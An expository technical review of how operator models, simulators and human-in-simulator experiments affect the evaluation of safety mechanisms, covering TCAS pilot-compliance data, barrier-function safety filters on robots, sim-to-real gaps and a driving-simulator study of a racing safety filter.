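*What's Going On Up There?* (Drozdowski and Michalski, 2020) found 1,373 resolution advisories in radar data from more than nine million flight hours in the busy airspace of western and central Europe, or one every 6,567 flight hours. Eight seconds after the first advisory, only 38% of pilots had achieved the required vertical speed. Another 58% had responded too weakly or in the opposite direction, and the remaining 4% had responded too strongly.

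Much of this apparent disobedience came from the scoring. Suppose an aircraft is climbing at 2,100 feet per minute when TCAS tells the pilots to level off. A standard pilot waits 5 seconds and then slows the climb for 3 seconds, after which the aircraft is still climbing at about 650 feet per minute. A scorer who looks only at the vertical speed at that moment will record a failure, even though the pilot did what ICAO, the UN's aviation agency, expects.

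The two researchers later revised their study. In *The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs, TCAS mode selection* (Michalski and Drozdowski, 2022), they removed duplicate encounters, which left 1,176 first advisories that lasted at least 8 seconds, and added a second scoring method. Method A is the original one. Method B allows for the standard pilot's delay and acceleration. For a climb advisory, it calculates a target speed T from the vertical speed V₀ at the time of the advisory and the number of seconds t since then (once t exceeds 5):

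T = min{ V₀ + 483 · (t − 5), 1,500 } − 300

The 300 feet per minute allows for imprecise radar data. If an aircraft is descending at 1,000 feet per minute when the advisory arrives, the target after 8 seconds is a climb of about 150 feet per minute. Method A would already require a climb of roughly 1,200 feet per minute by then.

The table compares the results at eight seconds.

| Response | Method A | Method B |
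| --- | --- | --- |
| Followed | 38% | 55% |
| Too weak | 24% | 31% |
| No response | Not a separate category | 9% |
| Opposite direction | 34% | 1% |
| Excessive | 5% | 4% |

Michalski and Drozdowski suspect that Method A counts too many responses as opposite, but say that recordings from the aircraft may be needed to confirm this. IATA's *Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS)* recommends Method B to airlines. At twelve seconds, when a standard pilot would have had time to finish most manoeuvres, the two methods give almost the same result, with 55% followed under Method A and 54% under Method B. Only a little over half of pilots therefore seem to respond as the standard model assumes.

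The choice of scoring method greatly affects an operator model built from the data. In a model based on Method A, a third of simulated pilots would go the wrong way, compared with 1% in a model based on Method B. Under Method B, the standard pilot determines what counts as a good response, so field data are not a neutral check on the standard pilot here.

Simulator results depend just as much on the measure used. Pritchett and Fleming (2013), in *Pilot compliance to TCAS resolution advisories*, had airline pilots fly in simulated busy traffic near Dallas and urged them to use their best judgment. The pilots complied fully in only 68% of runs, but on average they complied for 96.6% of an advisory's duration. A summary could reasonably report either figure as "the compliance rate".

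Compliance also differs greatly between types of advisory and groups of pilots, which averages don't show. In the European data, at most about a third of pilots followed climb and descend advisories correctly, whichever method Michalski and Drozdowski used. Under Method B, pilots followed level-off advisories correctly much more often. By that method, airline pilots followed 59% of all advisories and business aircraft pilots followed 40%.

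The radar data have several weaknesses. The tracking system updates only every 4 seconds, and the messages that report an advisory carry no time stamp, so the advisory's exact start time is uncertain. The tracking software also estimates altitude and vertical speed imperfectly. Data from recorders on the aircraft would be better, but airlines don't usually share them. The study also did not examine why pilots failed to comply.

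Some aircraft could not have received a resolution advisory. In a 14-day sample of airline flights, 1.4% flew with TCAS out of service and another 0.6% reported a mode that gives traffic warnings but not resolution advisories. A simulation in which every airliner has a working TCAS leaves these flights out.

Ignoring an advisory is not always dangerous, because many are issued when the aircraft are already safely separated. About two-thirds of the European advisories were level-offs, which typically occur when two aircraft are climbing or descending quickly towards assigned altitudes 1,000 feet apart. TCAS does not take those assigned altitudes into account, so it predicts a collision. An earlier US analysis found that 51% of advisories came when the aircraft had the standard 500 feet of vertical separation, and 12% when they were approaching parallel runways. Pilots who expect such nuisance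 advisories might respond less readily to a real threat, and a fixed operator model cannot show this change in behavior.

The European data suggest that responding helps when aircraft come close. In one group of encounters with a climb advisory, the average vertical separation was 625 feet when the pilot followed the advisory and 297 feet when the pilot didn't respond. This is weak evidence, because only 2 pilots in that group followed the advisory and 17 didn't respond.

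### A separate response for each encounter

One improvement is to replace the perfectly obedient pilot with one who responds as often as real pilots do. In *Bayesian Network Model of Pilot Response to Collision Avoidance System Resolution Advisories*, Londner and Moss (2018) tested whether this change is enough.

They began with US radar recordings from 2008 to 2016. They kept encounters whose first advisory was a climb or descend, and excluded military flights, very short advisories and cases where TCAS reversed its advice. That left 80,955 encounters. They counted a pilot as responding if the aircraft reached at least 400 feet per minute in the right direction within 15 seconds. By this standard, 56% of pilots responded, but the standard is lenient, so the figure is not comparable with the European figure of one-third for climb and descend advisories.

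Next, they looked for the circumstances that predict a response. They used a Bayesian network, a diagram in which arrows connect variables and each variable's probability depends on the variables that point to it. Software proposed several networks from the data, and Londner and Moss chose one that balanced a good fit with simplicity. In that network, five variables determine the probability of a response:

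- whether the advisory opposes the aircraft's current vertical direction
- whether the aircraft are approaching parallel runways
- whether the advisory is to climb or descend
- the horizontal distance between the aircraft
- the aircraft's vertical speed

The first two had the most influence. Pilots responded to only 29% of advisories that opposed their current direction, and to 7% if they were also approaching parallel runways. Almost all of these parallel-runway advisories told a descending pilot to climb, which means abandoning the landing. Such pilots can often see the other aircraft and know it is heading for its own runway.

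The network yields a lookup table with a response probability for every combination of the five variables. Londner and Moss compared its predictions with what each pilot did, scoring a response as 1 and no response as 0. The typical (root mean square) error was 0.39. The best single probability to predict for every pilot is the average, 0.56, which gives an error of √(0.56 × 0.44), or about 0.50. The table is clearly better, but it still leaves much of the pilots' behaviour unexplained.

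Finally, Londner and Moss put the table into a simulation of 3,976,080 encounters. The radar recordings contained too few encounters that would have ended in a near-collision, so they drew the simulated encounters from an encounter model that produces many dangerous ones and weights each by how often it should occur. They restricted the analysis to encounters that begin with a climb or descend advisory. After weighting, these made up about 20% of all encounters but 88% of the collision risk.

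They compared three kinds of simulated pilot. The first always responded. The second responded with a probability of 66% in every encounter. The third used the lookup table, whose probabilities also averaged 66% over the simulated encounters. Pilots who responded did so with the standard delay and acceleration. Each pilot followed either all of the advisories in an encounter or none.

The risk ratio with the lookup table was 21% higher than with the constant 66% response rate when both aircraft had TCAS, and 11% higher when the other aircraft had only a transponder. These are relative increases, so a risk ratio of 0.20 would become about 0.24 in the first case. The two models had the same average response rate and differed only in which encounters the pilots responded to.

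### Why the average misleads

Consider encounters in which only one pilot can respond. Let p be the probability of a response, and let B be its benefit, meaning the amount by which responding reduces the probability of a near-collision. TCAS then removes an amount of risk pB in each encounter. Write p as its average E[p] plus a deviation d. Averaging over all encounters gives

E[pB] = E[p] · E[B] + E[d · B]

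Since d averages to zero, the last term is the covariance of p and B:

E[pB] = E[p] · E[B] + Cov(p, B)

A model with the same response probability everywhere leaves out the second term, the covariance. If pilots respond less often when the benefit is greater, the covariance is negative and the model makes TCAS look safer than it is. If they respond more often when the benefit is greater, the model makes TCAS look less safe than it is.

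Suppose mild and serious encounters are equally common, with p = 0.9 and B = 0.1 in mild ones and p = 0.3 and B = 0.5 in serious ones. The true average risk removed is (0.09 + 0.15)/2 = 0.12. The averaged model uses p = 0.6 in both, which multiplied by the average B of 0.3 gives 0.18. If the average risk without TCAS is 0.35, the true risk ratio is 0.23/0.35, or 66%, while the averaged model gives 0.17/0.35, or 49%.

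When both aircraft have TCAS, the benefit of one pilot's response also depends on what the other pilot does, so the full formula has more terms. Londner and Moss still found the same pattern in their simulation, with response probability generally falling as the benefit rose.

Part of that pattern may come from how they combined their data. The response probability dropped sharply in encounters where responding would reduce the probability of a near-collision by more than 0.66. In the simulation, these were typically head-on encounters in level flight. The real encounters with the same five values were more varied, and some took place during orderly procedures such as parallel departures, where the pilots could probably see each other. Real pilots' decisions to ignore harmless encounters may therefore have led some simulated pilots to ignore serious threats.

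Londner and Moss acknowledge this mismatch but still conclude that averaged models can underestimate collision risk. The formula supports this general conclusion, but the 21% figure is much less certain. Their radar data don't record whether a pilot had seen the other aircraft, and more data of the same kind wouldn't solve that problem.

The choice of operator model can also affect the design of the alert. Suppose a climb would reduce the probability of a near-collision by 0.50 and a descent by 0.45. With the standard pilot, the climb is better. But away from parallel runways, US pilots responded to 58% of climb advisories and 69% of descend advisories. At those rates, the expected reduction is 0.58 × 0.50 = 0.29 for the climb and 0.69 × 0.45 = 0.31 for the descent, so the descent is better. Londner and Moss also warn that an averaged model can favour the worse of two alert systems if one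 of them tends to issue advisories that pilots ignore when they matter most. Espindle and colleagues' ranking of TCAS versions was robust to the overall response rate, but varying that rate would not reveal this kind of error.

### Operator models in learning research

Researchers who train software agents and robots face the same difficulty, often with less data about people. Their simplest operator model is a scripted oracle, which follows a fixed rule and usually makes no mistakes. Riedl and Harrison's simulated human also follows a script. An oracle, like a gridworld, is better at exposing faults in an agent than at ruling them out. A success with an oracle, like the 1.59% risk ratio with two standard pilots, is little evidence of what happens when people don't respond.

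A noisily rational model allows for mistakes. It gives each action a a utility U(a), meaning how good the action is for the operator, and chooses with probability

P(a) = exp(β · U(a)) / sum over all actions a′ of exp(β · U(a′))

The number β sets how reliably the operator picks the better action. At β = 0 the choice is random, and as β grows the operator approaches perfection. If the choice is between responding and not responding, and responding is better by B, the probability of a response is

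p = 1 / (1 + exp(−β · B))

The noisily rational operator looks more human than an oracle, but the model assumes that people make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. That makes the covariance of p and B positive, whereas Londner and Moss found the opposite with pilots. The table applies three models to the two encounters from the earlier example. All three have an average response of 0.6, which requires a β of about 1.38 for the noisily rational operator.

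| Operator | p in the mild encounter | p in the serious encounter | Average risk removed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The pilots in the example | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.12 |
| Same response everywhere | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.18 |
| Noisily rational | 0.53 | 0.67 | 0.19 |

The noisily rational model is the least accurate here, even though it is more sophisticated than the constant. It could do better if U described the benefit as the operator perceives it. A pilot may think an advisory is pointless because they have the other aircraft in sight, or because they have mistaken a different aircraft for the threat. To model this, the researcher would need to know what operators see and believe, which is harder to measure than whether they responded.

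Imitation learning avoids assumptions about utility by training a program to copy recorded human behaviour. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll et al., 2019) used this approach in a simplified version of the cooking game Overcooked, where two players have to work together. Agents that had practised with copies of themselves did very well with those copies but much worse with a model of human play. Agents that had practised with a human model did better. They also did better with real players, but their advantage was smaller than in the tests with the imitation model.

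Londner and Moss's lookup table is also a kind of imitation model, since it predicts what pilots will do from what they did before. Like most imitation models, it is weak in situations with few examples. The table gives a response probability of 0.5 for any combination of the five variables that never occurred in the radar data. An imitation model for a stop button would have a similar gap, because most recordings of people supervising a reliable machine show nobody pressing the button.

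A language model can also play the operator. A researcher describes the person's role and the situation in a prompt, and the model replies or chooses an action. This is convenient for situations with no recorded examples, because the model can always produce an answer. However, the description may remove part of the operator's task. A real supervisor has to notice the alert among other things on the screen, interpret it and act within seconds. If the prompt states that an alert has just appeared, the model has no chance to miss it. Its choice is therefore weak evidence about reaction times or lapses of attention, even if the reasons it gives sound human.

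Overall agreement with real people is also a poor way to check such a model. Suppose a simulated operator makes the same choice as people in 95% of situations. The other 5% are emergencies, in which the simulated operator always presses the stop button but people press it only half the time. Overall agreement is then 97.5%, yet the simulation misses every failure to stop the machine. A useful comparison would report the response rate in emergencies separately, along with how quickly people and the model responded.

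## Testing with a model in place of the machine and its surroundings

A simulated test usually needs a model of the machine and its surroundings as well as one of the operator. Many safety filters also contain a model of the machine, which they use to predict the effect of each command. If the filter and the simulator use the same model, every prediction is correct in the simulation, so the test can't show how well the filter works when some of its predictions are wrong, as always happens on a real robot.

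### What a safety proof assumes

Proofs that a filter keeps a machine safe often rest on a barrier condition. For a machine that acts in steps, the condition is

h(f(x, u)) − h(x) ≥ −α · h(x)

The barrier function h is negative in unsafe states and zero or more in all others. Here x is the state, u is a command and f(x, u) is the next state. The left-hand side is the change in h over one step, and the fraction α limits how much of h one step may use up. These terms have the same meaning in Oh and colleagues' racing filter, which uses the safety value V as h.

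Adding h(x) to both sides gives h(f(x, u)) ≥ (1 − α) · h(x), so if h starts at zero or above, it never becomes negative. The proof assumes that some available command always satisfies the condition and that f describes the real machine.

In practice, a filter has only an estimate of f. Suppose the error in its prediction can lower h by up to e in each step. If h starts at h₀, the guarantee after k steps is only

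h ≥ (1 − α)^k · h₀ − (e/α) · (1 − (1 − α)^k)

The subtracted part grows towards e/α. If h is a distance, α is 0.1 and each prediction is up to 1 cm too optimistic, the machine may end up 10 cm inside the forbidden zone. Engineers can allow for this by starting the zone 10 cm earlier, but only if they know e. A larger α also reduces the overshoot, but it lets the machine approach the limit faster, possibly too fast for its brakes.

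Delays are an easily overlooked source of error. A robot that moves at v = 2 m/s and brakes at b = 2 m/s² stops in v²/2b = 1.0 m, so a suitable barrier function is h = d − v²/2b, where d is the distance to the obstacle. If the robot starts to brake 1.2 m away, h is 0.2 m, and in a simulation without delays the robot stops 20 cm short of the obstacle. If the real brakes respond 0.3 s late, the robot first travels another 0.6 m at full speed. It therefore needs 1.6 m in total to stop, 0.4 m more than it has, and hits the obstacle at about 1.3 m/s.

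The repair is simple once somebody has measured the delay τ. The barrier function becomes h = d − vτ − v²/2b, which is −0.4 for this robot, so the filter would have had to act earlier. With a margin of 1.2 m, the robot could safely travel at no more than about 1.7 m/s. The simulated result is sensitive to small errors because a delay of 0.1 s uses up the entire 20 cm.

### A barrier filter on a humanoid

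In *Safe Execution of RL Policies via Acceleration-based CBF-QP Constraint Enforcement*, Muraccioli, Cariou and colleagues (2026) tested a barrier filter on a simulated and a real Unitree H1, a humanoid robot with 19 joints. A learned policy chose the leg movements 40 times a second. The filter corrected the commands 400 times a second to keep joint positions, joint speeds and motor torques within limits and to stop parts of the body from colliding. One version of the filter stayed as close as possible to the policy's torques, and the other stayed as close as possible to the accelerations those torques would produce.

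In simulation, neither version violated any limit. The table shows violations per second for the policy alone and for both versions on the real robot.

| Limit | Policy alone, simulated | Policy alone, real | Torque version, real | Acceleration version, real |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Joint position | 0 | 0.02 | 0 | 0 |
| Joint speed | 0 | 1.05 | 0.80 | 1.32 |
| Motor torque | 3.14 | 8.97 | 0 | 0 |
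| Total | 3.14 | 10.04 | 0.80 | 1.32 |

The torque version cut total violations on the real robot by 92%, but almost all of that reduction was in violations of the torque limits. Violations of the joint-speed limits fell only from 1.05 to 0.80 per second, and with the acceleration version they rose to 1.32. This is probably because the filter sets the torques itself and can cap them without predicting anything, whereas joint speed depends on how the real body responds. The runs lasted only about a minute each, so some of the differences in joint-speed violations may be due to chance.

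The official description of the H1 differed from the real robot by more than 8 kg, over 10% of its weight. Muraccioli and colleagues corrected part of the error by adding known masses and checking how well the robot followed position commands. Their filter also estimates outside forces while the robot runs, but the estimate lags when a foot hits the ground, which they think probably contributed to the remaining violations. The continuous-time version of the bound above that they derive for joint speeds also allows an overshoot proportional to the model error. This error was close to zero in the simulation, so the perfect simulated score is good evidence that the software solves its equations correctly but weak evidence about joint speeds on the real robot.

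The same filter did better on a Kinova Gen3, a robot arm with seven joints, where it eliminated the violations on the hardware too. An arm on a fixed base has no footfalls, and the researchers could command its torques directly, which the H1 does not allow. Simulated results for a machine like the arm probably carry over to the hardware more easily.

A proof also covers only the dangers that h describes. In another experiment, Muraccioli and colleagues commanded the simulated H1 to walk very fast, with 200 trials per controller. Both versions of the filter again prevented every violation, yet every filtered run ended in a fall, after a median of about 3 seconds. The barrier functions covered joints, torques and self-collisions but not balance, so counting only violations would have missed the falls.

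The other assumption, that a suitable command exists, failed on simulated uneven ground, where the filter sometimes found no command that satisfied all the limits at once. It then fell back on damping the joints or on using the policy's own torques, capped at the motors' limits, and the proof covers neither of these fallbacks.

### A safety score that did not notice the collisions

A model can also be part of the measure of safety. In *Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Post-Training Reachability Verification for Robot Navigation*, He, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained a policy to drive a robot to a goal past eight cylindrical obstacles in a simulated 10-by-10-metre arena. They then put the policy on a Clearpath Jackal, a small wheeled robot, in a laboratory with a matching layout and ran 500 trials.

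| Measure | Simulation | Real robot |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reached the goal | 98.3% | 90.0% |
| Collided | 1.7% | 8.0% |
| Safety rate, all runs | 99.1% | 99.2% |
| Safety rate, runs that ended in a collision | 94.4% | 91.0% |

Collisions became almost five times as frequent, while the safety rate stayed the same. He and colleagues conclude from the unchanged safety rate that the policy keeps its verified safety margins in the real world. That is true of the margins as they define them, but margins defined this way have little to do with whether a run ends safely.

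The safety rate is the percentage of recorded states, not of runs, that count as safe. For each state, software works out the range of commands the policy might give if its observations were slightly wrong. It then picks nine commands from that range, predicts the robot's motion under each over one control step, and counts the state as safe if none leads to a collision. A robot can pass this check dozens of times on the way to an obstacle and fail only in the last few steps. On the real robot, 91.0% of the states in runs that ended in a collision counted as safe, so the safety rate would have been around 91% even if all 500 trials had ended in a collision.

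The predictions come from a kinematic model, which describes how a wheeled robot moves at given speeds but ignores the forces needed to reach those speeds. The robot in the braking example would still pass such a check when it was too late to stop, because the model leaves out stopping distance. He and colleagues themselves attribute the lower success rate to problems with physical deployment, including sensor noise and actuation delays.

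The simulated robot was a TurtleBot3, which is smaller than the Jackal, so the drop combines the effects of simulation errors and a change of robot, and the design can't separate the two. The researchers could separate them by simulating a Jackal or by also running the policy on a real TurtleBot3. The 500 real trials are still much better evidence than most robot studies provide, and the most useful figure from them is the collision rate.

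### Missing parts

Some simulation errors come from leaving out an object rather than from using a wrong number. In *Multiagent Reinforcement Learning with Neighbor Action Estimation*, Luo, Chen and Liu (2026) trained two UR5e robot arms to lift an industrial component together. The arms can damage the component by pulling apart or squeezing, so the simulated attempt ended whenever the distance between the grippers changed by more than 2 cm. In the simulation, this kept the force below 30 newtons.

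On the real arms, a policy that respected the limit could still squeeze too hard. The simulator's model of the gripper left out the coupler, a small connecting part. Luo and colleagues tightened the limit to 1.5 cm and 1 cm rather than rebuilding the model, and trained the existing policy for another 200,000 steps. The real arms then lifted the component without damaging it.

Tightening the limit was sensible because the error and its direction were known. But the new limit compensates for one missing part in one task, and a different component or gripper might need another value. The paper also does not report how many times the real arms performed the lift, so the experiment shows that the repair can work but not how reliably it does.

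Timing also differed. The policy issued 4 commands a second because training was unstable at higher rates, but the real arms needed 20. Luo and colleagues stretched each command over five control cycles and interpolated between commands. They also added a safety check on the real arms that discards any command that differs too much from the previous one. This check was not part of the simulated training, so the simulated runs provide no evidence about how it behaves.

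### Why random variation is not enough

Domain randomization is a common way to prepare a policy for an imperfect simulator. Developers train the policy in many versions of the simulated world, drawing masses, friction and other parameters at random, in the hope that reality resembles one of them. If the policy must also keep something such as the number of collisions within a limit, they usually apply the limit to the average over all versions.

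*SPiDR* (As, Qu and colleagues, 2025) explains why a policy that stays within a limit on average across simulated versions of the world may still exceed it in reality. The policy may exceed the limit in some versions, and the real world may resemble one of those. All the versions may also share the same mistake, in which case sampling more of them doesn't help.

Their counterexample involves a single choice between two options. Each option leads either to a state that earns reward and incurs cost in every later step, or to a state that does neither. Suppose option A leads to the costly state 55% of the time in every simulated version but 60% of the time in reality, and option B leads to it 50% of the time in every simulated version but 55% in reality. If the limit allows the costly state 55% of the time, training chooses A, because A earns more reward and stays exactly within the limit in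 simulation. In reality, A exceeds the limit and only B is safe. The simulator is wrong by only 5 percentage points for each option, and the example also works with much smaller errors.

The paper also bounds the damage. Under some continuity assumptions,

real cost ≤ average simulated cost + (γL / (1 − γ)) · D

D is the distance between the next state in simulation and in reality, averaged over the situations the policy visits in simulation. L describes how strongly the expected future cost depends on the state, and γ discounts later costs as it does later rewards in Q-learning. When γ is 0.99, the factor γ/(1 − γ) is 99, so small errors at each step can add up to a large error in the total cost.

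Computing D requires data from the real machine, so SPiDR uses an estimate instead. At each step, several versions of the simulator predict the next state, and SPiDR adds a penalty to the cost in proportion to how much the predictions vary. The policy then learns to avoid situations where the predictions differ.

As and colleagues tested this on a remote-controlled race car, with five trials per policy, and on a Unitree Go1, a four-legged robot, with ten. Ordinary domain randomization met the cost limit in simulation but clearly exceeded it on both machines, while SPiDR met it on both. The real car often overshot the target under the ordinary policy but not under SPiDR's, which was slower. The trials are few, but the failure of ordinary randomization is the more important result here, because even a few clear failures show that meeting the limit in simulation does not guarantee meeting it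 on a real machine.

SPiDR assumes that reality lies close to the range of simulated versions. Disagreement between the versions cannot reveal an error they all share. If none of them includes the 0.3 s delay or the coupler, their predictions may be similar and all be wrong.

Success on hardware also doesn't confirm a proof if the experiment did not meet the proof's assumptions. Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, give a bound on how far a policy can exceed a safety limit during training. The bound requires a minimum number of practice episodes before each update, and that number grows with the number of parameters in the policy. For 100,000 parameters, gradient estimates between −1 and 1, a tolerated error of 0.1 and a 1% chance of failure per update, their formula gives a minimum of roughly 350 million episodes per update.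 They state that their experiments did not meet this requirement or some of the others. Their small drone still avoided real obstacles, which is encouraging for the policy, but the theorem does little to explain that success. The theorem also applies to the environment in which the policy was trained, which was a simulator.

### What researchers have studied

In driving research, Lambertenghi and colleagues searched 4,195 publications for work on the reality gap, the difference between what happens in a simulation and in the corresponding real situation. Of the 235 studies they kept, 179 (76%) were attempts to reduce the gap and the other 56 only measured it.

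The studies cover the six components of a driving test unevenly. In the mapping, 84 studies are mainly about perception and 51 about the scenario, meaning the road, weather and events. Another 21 are mainly about actuation (steering, braking and the motion of the car) and 15 about the behaviour of traffic. None is mainly about localization, although seven address it. The remaining studies address several aspects or the whole system.

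Studies that try to reduce the gap between simulation and reality also concentrate on a few techniques. Of these studies, 56 add real equipment to the simulation and 41 generate or alter content, often to make simulated camera images look real. Only two imitate the timing of the car's computer, though hardware-in-the-loop tests can also reveal delays, and only three put a person in the loop. These priorities are close to the reverse of what one would want when testing a safety mechanism that has to brake in time or alert a driver.

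Paper counts are a rough guide to effort and don't measure quality. The mapping covers only English-language, peer-reviewed work since 2018, so it misses companies' internal work, and manufacturers may well know a great deal about their own delays.

Of the studies, 94% describe a procedure for measuring the gap or checking that it has been reduced. But only 61 report several categories of measurement, so the rest can't show whether an improvement in one category carried through to another. Lambertenghi and colleagues point out that even measuring several categories does not establish the link. To establish it, researchers would need to change one component at a time and see whether the verdict changes.

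### Comparing runs and verdicts

The most direct way to measure the gap is with paired runs, in which engineers run the same software through the same scenario in simulation and on the real machine. Lambertenghi and colleagues cite a study by Fremont and colleagues that specified scenarios in simulation and repeated matching ones with a real vehicle. The Jackal figures from He and colleagues are overall rates, not paired results, so they don't show whether the real robot collided in the situations where the simulated one did.

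Paired runs can compare a quantity, such as stopping distance, or a verdict, such as pass or fail, but quantities reveal more. If the braking robot starts 2 m from the obstacle and stops after 1.0 m in simulation and 1.6 m in reality, it passes both runs, but the difference in stopping distance shows that the simulator is wrong. The verdicts would differ only if the robot started between 1.0 m and 1.6 m from the obstacle.

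Verdicts are closer to what a safety engineer wants to know, and they fit in a small table. This example uses invented numbers for 200 scenarios that engineers ran both with the model and with the real machine in its surroundings.

| | Failed in reality | Passed in reality |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Failed in simulation | 12 | 8 |
| Passed in simulation | 6 | 174 |

The simulated and real verdicts agree in 186 of 200 scenarios, or 93%, but a useless simulator that passed every scenario would agree in 182, or 91%. The simulation missed 6 of the 18 real failures, and 8 of the 20 failures it reported were false alarms. These errors nearly cancel in the overall failure rate, which is 10% in simulation and 9% in reality. For a safety claim, the 6 missed failures matter most because they create false confidence, and neither the agreement rate nor the failure rate shows them.

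Engineers rarely repeat every scenario on a track. Suppose they repeat all 20 simulated failures but only 20 of the 180 simulated passes, chosen at random. They would learn a lot about false alarms, but they would have about an even chance of choosing none of the 6 passes that fail in reality, in which case their table would show no false confidence.

Simulated and real tests can also disagree by chance. If a pedestrian scenario ends in a collision half the time, both in a perfect simulator and on the track, single runs will disagree half the time. Lambertenghi and colleagues note that simulators can give different results in repeated runs of the same scenario, and real vehicles can too. Engineers therefore need to repeat each scenario several times in the simulator and on the track before they attribute a disagreement to the simulator.

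### Correct rankings with wrong failure rates

Robot researchers often need a simulator only to rank competing methods correctly. In *H2RBench*, Xiao, Zhan and colleagues (2026) compared four methods that teach a robot arm partly from videos of people. The arm had to place a mug on a plate, stack bowls, put a toy donut on a peg and pack toys into a box. The researchers measured each method's success rate on each task, both in simulation and with a real arm, then calculated how well the two sets of rates matched.

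The Pearson correlation, which measures how closely the points follow a straight line, was 0.89. The Spearman correlation, which uses ranks instead of rates, was 0.85. Both would be 1 for a perfect match. The mean maximum rank violation measures how far apart the real success rates are when the simulation puts a pair of combinations in the wrong order. It was 0.06, so the ordering mistakes mostly involved combinations with similar real success rates.

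These are good results, but part of the correlation probably comes from differences in difficulty between the tasks. In simulation, the four methods averaged 65% success with the mug and 13% with the peg. A simulator that reproduced only this difference in difficulty would already achieve a fairly high correlation over all 16 combinations, even if it ranked the methods poorly within each task. Xiao and colleagues also trained separate policies for the two settings, using simulated robot demonstrations for one and real demonstrations for the other. The comparison is therefore better evidence that simulation can help choose a method than that it can predict how a particular policy will perform. It also measures only task success, so a robot that puts the mug on the plate can count as successful even if it knocks over everything else on the table first.

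Even a perfect correlation leaves the failure rate open. Suppose three safety filters fail as follows.

| Filter | Failures in simulation | Failures in reality |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0.1% | 1% |
| B | 0.2% | 2% |
| C | 0.4% | 4% |

Both correlations are exactly 1, because neither changes when all the real rates are ten times higher. The simulator correctly identifies A as the best filter. But if the requirement is a failure rate of at most 0.5%, all three pass in simulation and all three fail in reality. This kind of error wouldn't matter for Espindle and colleagues' comparison of TCAS versions, which needed only the ranking, but it can invalidate a claim that a filter is safe enough to use.

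If the ratio between real and simulated failures were always the same, a few real trials would be enough to correct the simulated rates, and there are more careful statistical methods for combining the two kinds of run. But the ratio can differ between systems, because some depend more than others on what the simulator models inaccurately. For example, a filter that makes the robot brake 1.2 m before an obstacle and one that makes it brake at 1.7 m both pass in a simulation without delays. A benchmark that also rewards speed would rank the first higher because it loses less time to braking, but with a delay of 0.3 s, only the first crashes.

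## Testing with people in a simulator

Experiments with real people in a simulator don't need an operator model. Participants can misread an alert, resist a safety filter or react too late, and researchers can stage emergencies that would be too dangerous on a road. But the machine and its surroundings are still simulated, and the participants know that a crash can't hurt them. The results apply to real use only as far as the experiment reproduces the conditions operators would face.

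### A racing filter and 83 drivers

Oh and colleagues divided their 83 participants into three groups. Of these, 29 drove with the new filter, which limits how fast the safety value V may fall. Another 29 drove with a last-resort filter, which intervenes only when V reaches zero, and the remaining 25 drove without a filter. The groups had similar driving experience, with averages between 2.17 and 2.28 on a scale from 1 (no driving at all, even in a simulator) to 5 (real car racing). These averages are close to the level of an ordinary driver who has never raced.

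The participants drove a simulated BMW around the Silverstone circuit, with one slower car to overtake. The simulator did not reproduce the car's motion. Whenever the car left the track or hit the other car, the software recorded a failure and put the car back on the track at a standstill.

Everybody drove three sessions:

- 5 minutes without a filter
- 10 minutes with the group's filter, or with none
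- 5 minutes without a filter

Before the second session, all three groups heard that they might receive AI assistance. This controls for a placebo effect, since people may feel safer just because they believe a computer is helping them.

The researchers counted failures per minute. For collisions, they counted only the minutes spent close to the other car, because a driver can't hit a car that is far away. They also measured how much each filter changed the driver's commands:

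input modification = ‖u_driver − u_applied‖

Here u combines steering, accelerator and brake, and the bars denote the length of the difference. The result is 0 when the filter does not change the command. After each session, participants rated how confident, in control and satisfied they felt, and how smooth the drive was.

The table shows how the new filter compared with the two alternatives in the second session.

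| Measure | Compared with no filter | Compared with the last-resort filter |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All failures | Fewer | No significant difference |
| Collisions | No significant difference | No significant difference |
| Confidence | Higher | No significant difference |
| Feeling of control | No significant difference | Higher |
| Smoothness | No significant difference | Higher |
| Satisfaction | Higher | Higher |

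The new filter intervened 30.3% of the time and the last-resort filter 19.7%, but the average input modification was only 0.184 with the new filter, against 0.305 with the last-resort filter. It isn't entirely clear whether these averages cover the whole session or only the interventions. If they cover the whole session, a typical intervention changed the input by 0.184/0.303, or about 0.61, with the new filter and by about 1.55 with the last-resort filter. If they cover only the interventions, both filters made about the same total correction, but the new one made smaller changes more often. Drivers seem to prefer frequent small corrections to occasional large ones.

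That preference matters for safety. Oh and colleagues give the example of lane-keeping systems that bounce the car between the lane markings. Some drivers disable these systems even though they reduce lane departures. The two racing filters would have had similar results in a test that counted only failures.

Some of the paper's conclusions go beyond its data. Oh and colleagues conclude that the new filter is at least as robust as the last-resort filter, but their experiment only failed to detect a significant difference between the two. They also conclude that the new filter does not reduce drivers' feeling of control compared with no filter, although drivers without a filter gave the highest average ratings for both control and smoothness. To support either conclusion, they would have to choose the largest acceptable difference in advance and show that the data rule out anything larger.

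The collision figures are also hard to interpret. Many participants tried to overtake in places where racing drivers wouldn't, and often went too fast and left the track afterwards. Oh and colleagues think they may therefore have undercounted collisions among drivers without a filter.

The questionnaire covered each topic with two opposite statements, so a consistent person who agreed with one should disagree with the other. Answers about the feeling of control were reasonably consistent, with a Cronbach's alpha (a measure of consistency) of 0.716. For the predictability of the assistance, alpha was only 0.175, which for two statements corresponds to a correlation of about 0.1, so the evidence that drivers considered the last-resort filter unpredictable is weak. The comparison with the group that had no filter is also odd, because those drivers rated assistance they did not receive.

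Both filters used safety values that a neural network had learned in the same simulator, on the same circuit and in ideal weather, over more than three weeks of training. Testing any filter against the model it was built on gives little evidence about what happens when its predictions are wrong, but this experiment is much better evidence about how people react to the corrections.

The researchers also made limited use of an operator model. After trying the filter themselves, they chose to let V fall by at most 30% per step. They then replaced the participant with a driving program and tested ten settings for ten minutes each. The 30% limit again gave the best balance between small corrections and a smooth ride when their three measures were weighted equally. The program was useful for tuning the limit, but the researchers could not have used it to find out whether the filter felt jerky.

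### Did the drivers come to rely on the filter?

The third session tests for over-reliance on the filter. People who trust it to catch their mistakes may learn less about driving the car, which should show once the filter is removed.

The unassisted group's average final lap time improved from session to session. Both filter groups were fastest in the second session, when they had help. They slowed down in the third and were slightly slower than the unassisted group. Oh and colleagues see a tendency towards over-reliance, but none of these differences was statistically significant.

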